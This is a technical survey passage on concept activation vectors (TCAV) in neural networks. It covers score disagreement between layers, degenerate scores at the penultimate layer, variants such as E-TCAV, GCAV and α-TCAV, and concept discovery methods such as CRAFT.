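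Suppose the later layer doubles the first of two activations and leaves the second unchanged, so $b_1 = 2a_1$ and $b_2 = a_2$. If the concept boundary at the earlier layer is $a_1 + a_2 = 0$, then the boundary $b_1/2 + b_2 = 0$ at the later layer divides the images in the same way. Its normal is (0.5, 1) instead of (1, 1), but by the chain rule, the direction would have to become (2, 1) to keep the sensitivity the same for every logit. If the logit is $b_1 - b_2$, the sensitivity is 1 at the earlier layer and −0.5 at the later one, before scaling the CAVs to length one.

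Average pooling is a clean test of this effect because it is a linear map. Aslam and colleagues computed TCAV scores for two image classifiers, both at the last block and after pooling. They defined the agreement between two layers as 1 minus the average absolute difference between the layers' TCAV scores.

| Images | Inception v3, difference of means | Inception v3, SVM | ResNet-50, difference of means | ResNet-50, SVM |
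|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 1.000 | 0.420 | 1.000 | 0.913 |
| Skin lesions | 1.000 | 0.708 | 1.000 | 0.762 |
| Synthetic shapes | 0.963 | 0.742 | 0.955 | 0.833 |
| ImageNet | 1.000 | 0.942 | 1.000 | 0.950 |

If the example images are the same at both layers, the difference of means must give identical scores, so the small shortfall for synthetic shapes presumably comes from using different random sets. There is no nonlinearity between the two layers or after them, so a nonlinearity can't explain the SVM's disagreement.

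For the concept "necktie" and the class "not blond", the SVM's average score in Inception v3 was 0.533 before pooling and 1.000 after it. Only linear steps follow the block before pooling, so each CAV's score there is either 0 or 1. The reported standard deviation of 0.507 fits 16 of the 30 CAVs scoring 1 and 14 scoring 0, so the average of 0.533 does not mean that the effect was weak.

The difference of means is less reliably better than the SVM when there are nonlinear layers between the layers being compared. In a RoBERTa model that detects toxic comments, the difference of means gave scores at five earlier layers that agreed perfectly with those near the output, while the SVM's agreement was between 0.44 and 0.70. But on ImageNet, the SVM agreed better at the second-to-last block of ResNet-50, with 0.932 against 0.662. Aslam and colleagues suspect that the difference of means gives a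 worse direction for this more complex task. Their ImageNet test used only the concept "stripes", so the result may not hold for other concepts.

Agreement between layers isn't evidence of accuracy either, since a method that always returned a score of 1 would agree perfectly. *Navigating Neural Space* tested accuracy by adding known concepts to images, such as a time stamped onto photographs of skin lesions. The true direction for an image is the difference between its activations with and without the stamp. The differences at two layers satisfy the consistency equation of Nicolson and colleagues exactly for that image, because both layers process the same two versions of it.

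At all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16, and on all three datasets tested, the difference of means was closer to the true directions than the SVM normal was, although the SVM separated the examples better. The comparison favors the difference of means by design, because the average of the true directions is itself a difference of means. But the true directions are a reasonable standard, because TCAV is supposed to measure what happens when the concept is added to an image.

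A second test, which didn't depend on closeness to a known direction, used synthetic pictures of birds in which a single body part defined each class, so the network had to use that part. The difference of means gave the strongest possible TCAV scores in all three networks tested, while classifier-based CAVs gave weaker scores in two of them. *Navigating Neural Space* still recommends classifiers for detecting whether a concept is present. One weakness of the difference of means is that it includes every systematic difference between the two sets of examples, even those unrelated to the concept.

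### Differences that are only noise

Sampling noise can look like a difference between layers. In *Adversarial TCAV*, Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020) fitted CAVs for the concept "tail" at a single layer of a VGG16 and used them to retrieve pictures of cats. Across 50 random seeds, the share of cat pictures retrieved ranged from 18% to 86%. If results can vary this much at one layer, comparing single runs at two layers gives little evidence about how the layers differ.

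Schnoor and colleagues give a formula for the resulting sign errors. For one input, let $\mu$ be the true sensitivity, $N$ the number of examples used to fit the CAV, and $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$ the standard deviation of the estimated sensitivity. If the errors follow a bell curve, the estimate is positive with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

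Suppose the true sensitivity is positive at both layers but only 0.4 standard errors above zero. Each estimate then has about a 66% chance of being positive, and two independent estimates have opposite signs about 45% of the time. Four times as many examples would reduce this to 33%. Researchers usually use the same images at both layers, so the errors aren't fully independent and the signs may differ less often in practice.

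Schnoor and colleagues recommend dividing each sensitivity by its estimated standard deviation before turning it into a vote. This would also help compare layers, because it distinguishes two clearly opposite sensitivities from two that are both close to zero.

### Training the layers to agree

He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, proposed combining the CAVs of all layers into one global concept activation vector. The method has three training stages:

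1. A separate autoencoder for each layer compresses that layer's CAVs into a code of fixed length, 4,096 numbers in two of the three networks tested. Its decoder learns to restore the original direction.
2. A small network brings the codes of one concept from different layers closer together and pushes them away from the codes of CAVs fitted to random images. A second penalty limits how far the codes can change.
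3. An attention module combines the aligned codes of a concept into one. The decoders translate the result back into a direction at each layer, and the user computes ordinary TCAV scores with these directions.

The third stage minimizes the variance of the TCAV scores across layers. A consistency penalty based on cosine similarity keeps the new directions close to those decoded from the aligned codes. By default, the variance has three times the weight of the penalty.

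He and colleagues tested nine class-concept pairs in three ImageNet classifiers, and the standard deviation across layers fell in all 27 cases. The table shows some results for the class "zebra".

| Network | Concept | Mean before | Mean after | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Striped | 0.783 | 0.699 | 0.185 | 0.042 |
| GoogLeNet | Dotted | 0.463 | 0.373 | 0.218 | 0.019 |
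| GoogLeNet | Zigzagged | 0.647 | 0.503 | 0.232 | 0.027 |
| ResNet50V2 | Striped | 0.593 | 0.597 | 0.073 | 0.050 |
| MobileNetV2 | Striped | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.145 | 0.017 |

Combining layers also protects against tampering with one of them. In an experiment by He and colleagues, the example images for "dotted" were altered so that their activations at one GoogLeNet layer resembled those for "striped". At that layer, the ordinary score of "dotted" for the class "zebra" rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the GCAV score, which combines layers, rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

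The method trains directly for low variance, so the lower variance doesn't show that the original differences were errors. A network may really respond differently to a concept at different layers, and the penalty would remove that difference too. The experiments with different settings suggest this is a serious risk. The next table gives the scores for "striped" and "zebra" in GoogLeNet.

| Weight of variance to consistency | Mean score | Standard deviation across layers |
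|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TCAV | 0.783 | 0.185 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.820 | 0.192 |
| 1 to 1 | 0.841 | 0.172 |
| 3 to 1 (default) | 0.699 | 0.042 |

When He and colleagues removed the consistency penalties from the second and third stages, the scores collapsed to about 0.5 at every layer. The layers then agreed almost perfectly, but the scores no longer contained any information about stripes. Changing the weights in the second stage also moved the mean to as low as 0.510, so instead of choosing a layer, the user must choose settings that can change the score just as much.

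The ReLU example from the start of this section shows that turning one CAV slightly can lower the loss by erasing a real difference between layers. The TCAV scores there are 1 and 0, so their variance is 0.25, which adds 0.75 to the loss at the default weight. Turning the later CAV by just over 8 degrees makes both scores 1, which removes the variance and adds only about 0.01 to the consistency penalty. Turning the earlier CAV by the same angle instead makes both scores 0 and has the same effect on the loss, so the loss doesn't favor either answer. GCAV can't turn each CAV freely, since all the directions come from one shared code, but its training rewards such changes.

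He et al. tested GCAV on photographs, for which nobody knows the correct score at each layer. Testing it on a dataset like Elements, where the labels follow a known rule, could show whether it moves contradictory scores toward the correct ones.

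## Sensitivity scores at the layer before the output

TCAV scores differ between layers partly because the gradient of a logit changes from input to input. At the penultimate layer the gradient is the same for every input, since only the linear readout lies between the activation and the logits. The score therefore takes very little computation there, but it measures much less than it does at earlier layers.

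### One dot product for every input

The readout computes $w_k \cdot a + b_k$ for class $k$. A step of length $\epsilon$ along a CAV $v$ changes this logit by

$$w_k \cdot (a + \epsilon v) + b_k - (w_k \cdot a + b_k) = \epsilon\, w_k \cdot v$$

Dividing by $\epsilon$ gives the conceptual sensitivity, $w_k \cdot v$. The activation $a$ cancels, so the sensitivity is the same for every input. Either all images of the class have a positive sensitivity or none do, so a single CAV gives a TCAV score of exactly 1 or 0. Aslam and colleagues state this as a theorem and call the effect affine degeneracy.

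The theorem holds at any layer followed only by affine steps. In ResNet-50 and Inception v3, this includes the full grid before average pooling, where each CAV for neckties scored either 0 or 1. Two blocks earlier in ResNet-50, Aslam and colleagues report a mean of 0.960 over 30 SVM-based CAVs for the same concept. Thirty scores of 0 or 1 can't average 0.960, so some of these scores must have been between 0 and 1.

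An all-or-nothing score can flip after a small change in the CAV. Suppose the readout weights are $w = (2, -1)$. The dot product of $w$ with the CAV (0.3, 0.5) is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the score is 1. With the CAV (0.2, 0.5), it is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the score is 0. The two CAVs are only 9 degrees apart, and scaling them to length one changes neither sign.

In a layer with 2,048 dimensions, a much smaller rotation of the CAV can be enough to change the sign of the score. The sign changes where the CAV is perpendicular to $w$, and about two thirds of random directions in such a space lie within 1.3 degrees of perpendicular to any given $w$. A CAV for a concept that has little to do with the class may lie just as close.

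The sign can also change when the predictions do not. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class shifts all the logits of an input by the same amount, and the softmax cancels this shift. If that vector is (0, 0.4), the weights in the example become (2, −0.6), and the score of the CAV (0.2, 0.5) changes from 0 to 1. Weight decay reduces this ambiguity during training because it shrinks any vector that all the classes share. Comparing two classes with $(w_k - w_j) \cdot v$ avoids it.

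### What an average over 30 CAVs measures

Researchers rarely rely on a single CAV. Aslam and colleagues average the scores of 30, and this average can fall between 0 and 1 even at the penultimate layer. But at that layer, it doesn't reflect differences between images of the class. An average of 0.7 there means that 21 of the 30 CAVs had a positive dot product with the readout weights. At an earlier layer, 0.7 could mean that stripes raise the zebra logit for 70% of zebra photographs.

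At this layer, a significant result also has a different meaning: it shows that the sign of one number is reproducible when the examples change, though the number can be tiny. With 30 votes of 0 or 1, a two-sided t-test at the 0.05 level rejects an average of 0.5 when 21 to 29 votes agree. If all 30 agree, their standard deviation is zero, so the t-statistic has a zero denominator.

For instance, suppose the dot product is 0.001 on average and varies between CAVs with a standard deviation of 0.0003. Practically every CAV then gives a score of 1, so the concept's overall score is perfect and highly significant even though the concept has a negligible effect on the logit. A more precise method of building CAVs makes such results more common, so low variance at this layer does not indicate a strong effect.

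The votes may also depend on the same concept images. For a dataset of synthetic shapes, Aslam and colleagues chose 200 images of each concept and compared them with 30 sets of other images. The resulting spread shows the effect of varying the other images but not the concept images, so a different 200 could reverse even a unanimous vote.

### The score as a comparison of outputs

With a difference-of-means CAV, the dot product has a simple interpretation. Let $\mu_C$ be the mean activation of the concept images and $\mu_R$ that of the other images. Adding and subtracting the bias gives

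$$w_k \cdot (\mu_C - \mu_R) = (w_k \cdot \mu_C + b_k) - (w_k \cdot \mu_R + b_k)$$

The readout is affine, so the logit of a mean activation equals the mean of the logits. The right-hand side is therefore the mean class-$k$ logit on the concept images minus the mean class-$k$ logit on the other images. It follows from the theorem that the TCAV score is 1 exactly when the concept images have the higher mean class-$k$ logit.

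The CAVs from the example illustrate the identity. Suppose the readout has weights (2, −1) and bias 0.5, and the mean activations are (2.3, 1.5) for the concept images and (2.0, 1.0) for the random images. The CAV is the difference of these means, (0.3, 0.5), and its dot product with the readout weights is 0.1. This equals the difference between the mean logits, 3.6 and 3.5. If another set of random images has the mean activation (2.1, 1.0), the CAV becomes (0.2, 0.5). The mean logit of the random images is then 3.7, which is higher than the concept images' 3.6, so the score falls from 1 to 0.

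Anyone who can run the model and read its logits can compute the score this way, without access to the layer, by running the model on both sets of images and comparing the average logits. They need the activations only to scale the CAV to length one, which divides the result by the distance between the two sets' mean activations. Scaling can't change a concept's score, but it can change the order of concepts ranked by the size of their sensitivities.

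The score also doesn't depend on the images of the class being explained. To score stripes for the class "zebra", the user needs striped images and other images, but no images of zebras.

The score depends as much on the comparison images as on the concept images. Kim and colleagues also proposed relative CAVs, which contrast a concept with related ones, such as stripes with a mixture of dots and meshes. At the penultimate layer, the difference-of-means version tests whether striped textures have a higher mean zebra logit than dotted and meshed ones. The result can differ from a comparison with random photographs, even with the same model and striped images.

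If the activations have undergone complete neural collapse, the comparison becomes simpler still. Every image then has the activation of its class, and the readout weights are a multiple $c$ of the class means. Let $q_C$ be the fraction of the concept images that belong to class $k$, and $q_R$ the same fraction among the other images. With $K$ equally spaced class means of length one, the difference in mean logits is

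$$\frac{cK}{K-1}(q_C - q_R)$$

The score for stripes and "zebra" is then 1 exactly when zebras are more common among the striped images than among the others. This depends on the two collections of images, so any network that has collapsed onto the same classes would produce the same score. Real networks keep more detail, and texture images may not belong to any trained class, so the formula describes only the extreme case.

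### Does the model use the concept?

A higher mean logit on striped images shows that the model's output is associated with stripes, but not that stripes cause the higher logit, because the striped images may differ from the rest in many other ways.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, constructed a case in which a concept's TCAV score did not match its effect on the network's predictions. Each image contained one bar, and the network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In a biased training set, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough training data, the network still ignored color, and changing a bar's color did not change its prediction. However, the TCAV score for color was 1.0.

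The mean-logit identity shows how this can happen. Suppose the logit for "vertical" is 4 for every vertical bar and −4 for every horizontal bar, whatever the color. If both orientations are equally common, 90% of the green bars are vertical, so the mean logit of green bars is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 4 = 3.2. The mean for red bars is −3.2. A difference-of-means CAV at the penultimate layer must therefore score 1, although the network doesn't use color. If each color set contained as many horizontal bars as vertical ones, the difference between the two mean logits would be zero.

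Goyal and colleagues define the causal effect of a concept as the average output on images with the concept added, minus the average output with it removed and everything else unchanged. They use ConExp, the difference between the mean outputs on images with the concept and images without it, only as a baseline. At the penultimate layer, the sign of TCAV with a difference of means is the same kind of baseline, computed with logits.

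Better example images can turn the association into a causal measurement. If every concept image is a copy of one of the other images with only the concept added, the difference in mean logits, and therefore the unnormalized sensitivity, is exactly the average causal effect of the edit on the logit for those images. Where exact editing is impossible, Goyal and colleagues generate the pairs with a variational autoencoder, a type of generative model, trained on the classifier's own data. They warn that the autoencoder can learn the correlations in that data and, for example, add cars when it should add only bicycles.

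The same problem weakens a check that Aslam and colleagues ran on their CAVs. They trained networks to detect blond hair in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photos. About 99.35% of the blond people in it wear no necktie, so the researchers expected the networks to treat neckties as evidence against blond hair. At the pooled layer, the necktie concept scored 1.000 for the class "not blond" in all three networks, and the researchers concluded that the CAVs point in the right direction. But people with neckties are less often blond than people without them, so almost any accurate hair classifier gives necktie wearers a higher mean "not blond" logit and would pass this test, even if it looks only at hair.

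Kim and colleagues, who introduced the original method, noted that the score could use the size of the sensitivity instead of its sign. *CEBaB* (2022), which estimates the causal effects of concepts on language models' behavior, does this. It passes each input's raw sensitivity through tanh to make it comparable with differences in probability. At a penultimate layer, however, the raw sensitivity is identical for all texts, so it can't be used to predict which texts an added concept would affect most.

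Averaging the sensitivities over a class gives a continuous score. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) proves that, under a condition on the model, this score is close to the average concept label among inputs with a given prediction. The theorem requires about 600 labelled examples for an error below 0.1 with 95% confidence. The paper interprets this average as the necessity of the concept for the prediction. It measures how often images predicted to be zebras are striped, whereas the mean-logit comparison measures how high the zebra logit is for striped images. Both can be computed from inputs and outputs without learning a concept direction.

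### The penultimate layer as a substitute for earlier ones

Aslam and colleagues propose E-TCAV, which computes scores only at the penultimate layer and uses them in place of scores from the last few layers before it. The method builds a difference-of-means CAV and takes its dot product with the readout weights. Ordinary TCAV must run every image of the class through the network and backpropagate a gradient for each one, but E-TCAV skips both steps.

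In tests on CelebA, this saved between 13% and 32% of the running time. The method replaces many gradients with one dot product, but the saving is modest, probably because both procedures still run all the concept and random images through the network. Those runs already produce the logits, so a user who only wants the sign could average the logits and skip computing the CAV as well.

The substitution is useful only if the penultimate scores resemble the earlier ones. Aslam and colleagues measure this with the same agreement score as in their pooling comparison. For each concept, it is the fraction of thresholds between 0 and 1 that have both layers' scores on the same side. With $T_{c,l}$ and $T_{c,p}$ as the scores of concept $c$ at an earlier layer and at the penultimate one, the average over the set $\mathcal{C}$ of concepts is

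$$\bar{A}(l, p) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \left(1 - |T_{c,l} - T_{c,p}|\right)$$

The tests covered 28 concepts and 50 concept-class combinations. The image classifiers were ResNet-50, Inception v3 and DenseNet-121, each tested on faces, skin lesions, synthetic shapes and ImageNet. The tests also included a RoBERTa model for detecting toxic comments, on a fifth dataset. The table shows each layer's agreement with the penultimate layer for difference-of-means CAVs, starting with the nearest layer and moving backwards through the network.

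| Network and data | Nearest layer | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, faces | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ResNet-50, skin lesions | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.903 | 0.885 |
| ResNet-50, synthetic shapes | 0.955 | 0.906 | 0.804 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1.000 | 0.662 | 0.631 | 0.352 | 0.244 |
| Inception v3, synthetic shapes | 0.963 | 0.843 | 0.784 | 0.237 | 0.257 |
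| Inception v3, ImageNet | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.787 | 0.438 | 0.665 |
| DenseNet-121, faces | 0.200 | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.529 | 1.000 |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 0.975 | 0.744 | 0.950 | 0.705 | 0.992 |
| RoBERTa, comments | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Aslam and colleagues conclude that agreement is mostly above 0.75 up to the fourth layer before the penultimate one. For the image classifiers, 38 of the 48 results for those four layers are above 0.75. Eight of the 38 were certain in advance, because only average pooling, which is linear, separates the nearest layer of ResNet-50 and Inception v3 from the penultimate layer. Of the other 40 results, 30 are above 0.75.

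The ten exceptions are substantial. In ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where stripes were the only concept, agreement drops from 1.000 to 0.662 within one block and reaches 0.244 at the fifth. Nicolson and colleagues had seen scores for the same concept change abruptly at the same second-to-last block of a ResNet-50, so the drop is unlikely to be specific to one experiment. Aslam and colleagues recommend SVM-based CAVs for complex data like ImageNet, where these CAVs agreed better. Users therefore need to know which kind of CAV suits their data before they can trust the shortcut.

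DenseNet's result of 0.200 on faces is stranger, because agreement at the next layer back is almost perfect. An agreement of 0.200 means the scores at the two layers differ by 0.8 on average, so most of them must have nearly reversed. DenseNet's architecture may explain this. Each dense layer adds 32 feature maps to those it receives, and the pooling step receives 1,024 in total. If the CAV was fitted only to the maps that one dense layer adds, it describes a small part of what reaches the readout. Those 32 maps can lower a logit for a concept while the other 992 raise it.

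### How far saturated scores inflate agreement

Scores of exactly 0 or 1 make high agreement easier to reach. Suppose 90% of the concepts score 1 for a class at each of two layers, the rest score 0, and the scores at the two layers are independent. Both scores are then expected to be 1 for 81% of the concepts and 0 for another 1%, so the expected agreement is 0.82, which is above the 0.75 mark.

When the penultimate score is exactly 0 or 1, the agreement for that concept is also the fraction of the class's images whose sensitivity has the same sign at the earlier layer as at the penultimate layer. Chance level is 0.5 if positive and negative signs are equally common, and higher if most signs are positive at both layers. Read this way, an agreement of 0.244 means that about three quarters of the sensitivities have opposite signs at the two layers, which is much worse than chance.

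The choice of concepts also matters. For faces, most of the tests used a classifier that distinguishes men from women, with the concepts "bald", "mustache", "wearing lipstick" and "wearing necktie". Nearly everyone with a mustache in a face dataset is a man, so the mean-logit comparison is almost certain to favor the class "male". An earlier layer that has begun to separate men from women is likely to give the same answer. Perfect agreement on these concepts therefore shows little about how the layers would compare on a concept that is not closely tied to either class.

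There are also fewer independent tests than combinations, because four of the five datasets have only two classes. If the readout gives the two classes opposite weights, a concept that scores 1 for one class at the penultimate layer scores 0 for the other, so the second combination mostly repeats the first.

A better baseline would pair each concept's penultimate score with the earlier-layer score of a different concept for the same class. If the mismatched pairs agreed almost as well as the matching ones, most of the agreement would come from saturation. This comparison would have very little data for RoBERTa, because those tests used only three concepts.

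E-TCAV also depends on choosing the right layer. RoBERTa's standard classification head contains a nonlinearity, so the theorem does not apply to the output of the last transformer block. Aslam and colleagues therefore used the dropout layer inside the head, which comes after the nonlinearity and directly before the final affine map. The same choice works for other models with a nonlinear head.

The agreement of 1.000 at all five preceding blocks is less surprising given that the concepts were "insult", "obscene" and "neutral". Insults and obscenities are forms of toxic language, and the comparison texts were random tweets. A working toxicity detector should give insulting comments a higher mean toxicity logit than ordinary tweets, and give the "neutral" texts, which a version of ChatGPT wrote, a low one. The result shows that these five blocks preserve this obvious contrast. A harder test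 would use a concept such as sarcasm, which occurs in both toxic and harmless comments.

### Why more data may not settle a neutral score

Wenkmann and Garreau saw the variance of TCAV scores level off in most settings, across images, tables of personal data, film reviews and models that combine images with text. They attribute this to borderline inputs, whose sensitivity is close to zero. At an earlier layer, only some inputs may be borderline, but at the penultimate layer all inputs share one sensitivity. If that sensitivity is close to zero, the entire class is borderline and the sign changes for all its images together, so adding more images of the class can't average out the changes.

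Schnoor and colleagues' formula for sign errors implies that the estimated sensitivity is positive with probability $p = \Phi(\sqrt{N}\mu/\sigma)$, where $N$ is the number of examples, $\mu$ is the true sensitivity and $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$ is the standard error. At the penultimate layer, $p$ is also the probability that a CAV scores 1, and the variance of the score is $p(1-p)$. The table compares a neutral concept with a weakly positive one.

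| Examples | Neutral ($\mu = 0$): chance of scoring 1 | Variance | Weak ($\mu = 0.05\sigma$): chance of scoring 1 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 0.25 | 69% | 0.21 |
| 400 | 50% | 0.25 | 84% | 0.13 |
| 1,600 | 50% | 0.25 | 98% | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.25 | over 99.9% | under 0.001 |

The neutral concept's CAV becomes ten times as precise between the first row and the last, but its score is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The score's variance stays at 0.25, the largest possible for a quantity between 0 and 1. The weak concept's score settles, but only after thousands of examples. Wenkmann and Garreau used between 10 and 300 random examples per CAV, so some of the plateaus they observed may belong to weak concepts whose scores would have settled with far more data.

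Averaging over several CAVs reduces the variance, but when the total number of examples is fixed, each CAV gets fewer of them. Dividing 400 examples among five CAVs leaves 80 for each. For the weak concept, this lowers the chance that a CAV scores 1 from 84% to 67%, so the average moves toward neutral. Wenkmann and Garreau, who favor several runs, and Schnoor and colleagues, who favor one CAV, disagree mainly over this tradeoff. Several runs give a steadier score, but it depends on how the user divides the examples.

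### A smooth vote in place of the sign

Schnoor and colleagues propose a graded vote, $\Phi(\alpha S)$, where $S$ is the sensitivity of one input and $\alpha$ controls the steepness of the curve. Their method, α-TCAV, approaches ordinary TCAV as $\alpha$ grows, and every score approaches 0.5 as $\alpha$ shrinks toward zero.

They single out two values of $\alpha$. One of them, $\alpha^\dagger = \sqrt{N}/\sigma$, divides each sensitivity by its standard error. The resulting vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the estimate and no prior preference for any value. The other, $\alpha^* = \alpha^\dagger/\sqrt{s-1}$, has the same expected score as an average over $s$ separate CAVs, with no larger variance. Their formulas give the following results for 400 examples and $s = 5$:

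| Method | Neutral: mean | Neutral: variance | Weak: mean | Weak: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard vote, one CAV | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.84 | 0.133 |
| Hard votes, average of five CAVs | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.67 | 0.044 |
| Smooth vote with $\alpha^*$ | 0.50 | 0.032 | 0.67 | 0.027 |
| Smooth vote with $\alpha^\dagger$ | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.76 | 0.056 |

The user has to estimate the standard error, which generally differs between inputs because their gradients differ. The covariance matrix of a difference-of-means CAV is the covariance of the concept activations divided by their number, plus the same quantity for the other activations. Schnoor and colleagues project this matrix onto each input's gradient to get that input's standard error.

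At the penultimate layer every gradient is $w_k$, and the projection turns covariances of activations into variances of logits. Let $m_C$ and $m_R$ be the mean class-$k$ logits of the $n_C$ concept images and the $n_R$ other images, and let $s_C^2$ and $s_R^2$ be the variances of those logits. The smooth score with $\alpha^\dagger$ is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_C - m_R}{\sqrt{s_C^2/n_C + s_R^2/n_R}}\right)$$

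The covariance formula and the mean-logit identity imply that the fraction is the statistic of Welch's t-test for two groups of logits. So at this layer, α-TCAV with a difference of means reduces to a standard test of whether a model's outputs differ between two sets of images.

In the earlier example, the mean logits were 3.6 for the concept images and 3.5 for the random images. If both groups have 50 images and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 0.2 and the smooth score is 0.69. With the random images whose mean was 3.7, the smooth score is 0.31. The hard score jumped from 1 to 0 between these two cases, while both smooth scores reflect weak evidence.

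The smooth score still doesn't measure the size of the effect. With 5,000 images per group and the same means of 3.6 and 3.5, the standard error is 0.02 and the score exceeds 0.999. The mean logits differ by 0.1 in both cases, and only the certainty about the sign has changed. Reporting the difference in mean logits next to the score would show how much a concept matters.

Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on bird photographs, with a nonlinear classifier on top of a fixed ResNet-18, so sensitivities could vary between images. They used ten attributes and ten bird classes, with 40, 160 or 400 examples per CAV, and redrew the examples 250 times in each setting. Scores from ordinary TCAV varied the most and those from the $\alpha^*$ version the least. The order of the concepts hardly changed, so smoothing mainly affects how certain the scores appear.

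The choice of reference direction made a larger difference. The pooled reference compared all birds that have an attribute with all birds that lack it, so it partly reflected species, since attributes are more common in some species than in others. The species-balanced reference made the comparison within each species and averaged the results. The two references often gave considerably different fractions of a class's images with positive sensitivity. The $\alpha^\dagger$ version matched the pooled reference best, while the more cautious $\alpha^*$ version was generally more robust when compared with the species-balanced one. A smooth vote can account for noise in the CAV, but if the examples mix an attribute with species, adding more examples only makes the estimate of the mixed direction more precise.

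## Finding concepts and ranking their importance near the output

TCAV can only test concepts that a user thinks of and provides examples for. If a network recognizes zebras partly by the dry grass around them, a user who tests only stripes and dots will not find this out. Concept discovery methods instead search the activations for directions, and the user then works out what each one represents. Many of these methods work at the penultimate layer, where some ways of ranking concepts are provably optimal, although the proofs guarantee less than "optimal" suggests.

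### Factoring activations into concepts

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, start with all the images that a network assigns to one class. They include the images it gets wrong, because they want to explain the network and not the labels. They cut random crops from these images, resize them, and record the pooled activation of each crop at a chosen layer. This gives a matrix $A$ with one row per crop, which they approximate as a product of two smaller matrices:

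$$A \approx UV^\top$$

Each column $v_i$ of $V$ is the direction of one concept, and each row of $U$ lists how strongly the concepts are present in one crop. Each crop's activation is roughly $u_1v_1 + u_2v_2 + \dots$, a weighted sum of a few directions. The user interprets a direction by looking at the crops in which it is strongest. For the class "chain saw", the concepts appeared to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

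Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that the main methods for discovering concepts all solve this problem, under different constraints. Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), restates the framework.

The earlier method ACE uses k-means clustering, which assigns each crop to exactly one concept, so it can't describe a crop that shows both stripes and grass. Principal component analysis (PCA) picks perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. It can miss a concept present in every image, such as the head in a class of dogs. CRAFT uses non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which allows no negative numbers in $U$ or $V$. Concepts can then only add to an activation, which tends to produce recognizable parts. NMF also needs non-negative activations, which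 a ReLU produces.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to compute the strength of each concept from an activation and rebuild the activation from those strengths, while keeping most of them at zero. It can have far more concepts than the layer has dimensions. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained some with 12,288 concepts on activations with 384 dimensions.

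The 2023 study compared three of the methods at the last layer of a ResNet-50 and averaged the results over ten ImageNet classes. Instability measures how much the directions change when the method is applied to a different subset of the images.

| Method | Relative reconstruction error | Share of strengths equal to zero | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |
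| K-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |

Fel and colleagues prefer NMF as a compromise. It reconstructs activations almost as well as PCA and is much more stable.

### Scoring the concepts

As with CAVs, a concept that is present in an activation need not affect the prediction. To estimate importance, the 2023 framework feeds the reconstructed activation into the rest of the network and examines how the class logit depends on the strengths $u_i$. Methods that researchers developed for scoring pixels can then score concepts:

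- The gradient is the derivative of the logit with respect to $u_i$. This equals the sensitivity along $v_i$, the quantity behind TCAV.
- Gradient-times-input multiplies that derivative by $u_i$.
- Integrated gradients averages the derivative along a straight path from zero strengths to the actual ones, then multiplies by $u_i$.
- Occlusion sets $u_i$ to zero and records how far the logit drops.
- RISE multiplies the strengths by random numbers between 0 and 1, many times over, and averages the logit while concept $i$ keeps its full strength.
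- Sobol indices, which CRAFT uses, also rely on random multipliers, but measure the share of the logit's variance that involves concept $i$.

Fel and colleagues also adapted three tests of concept importance scores. C-Deletion removes concepts one by one, starting with the most important, and records the logit after each removal. A good ranking makes the logit fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. C-Insertion starts with all concept strengths at zero and adds concepts back in the same order, so a larger area is better. C-μFidelity removes random groups of concepts and correlates the drop in the logit with the sum of each group's scores.

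### Why some scores are optimal at the penultimate layer

Only the affine readout follows the penultimate layer, so the logit of a reconstructed activation is

$$b + \sum_i u_i\,(w \cdot v_i)$$

Each concept makes a separate contribution $c_i = u_i\,(w \cdot v_i)$, which doesn't depend on the other concepts.

Suppose an image of a zebra contains three concepts, with strengths of 2 for stripes, 6 for grass and 2 for a fence. Each unit of stripes adds 3 to the "zebra" logit, each unit of grass adds 2, and each unit of fence subtracts 4. The contributions are therefore 6, 12 and −8, and with a bias of 1 the logit is 1 + 6 + 12 − 8 = 11. The table shows the score each method gives, the logit as C-Deletion removes the concepts, and the C-μFidelity correlation when it removes one concept at a time.

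| Method | Stripes | Grass | Fence | Logit after one, two and three removals | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | −4 | 5, −7, 1 | 0.91 |
| Gradient-times-input, integrated gradients, occlusion | 6 | 12 | −8 | −1, −7, 1 | 1 |
| RISE | 9 | 12 | 2 | −1, −7, 1 | 1 |
| Sobol indices | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.26 | −1, 7, 1 | 0.54 |

Three of the methods return the contributions themselves. RISE returns half of each contribution plus a constant, which leaves the order and the correlation unchanged. According to the theorems of Fel and colleagues, these four methods achieve the best possible results on all three tests at the penultimate layer.

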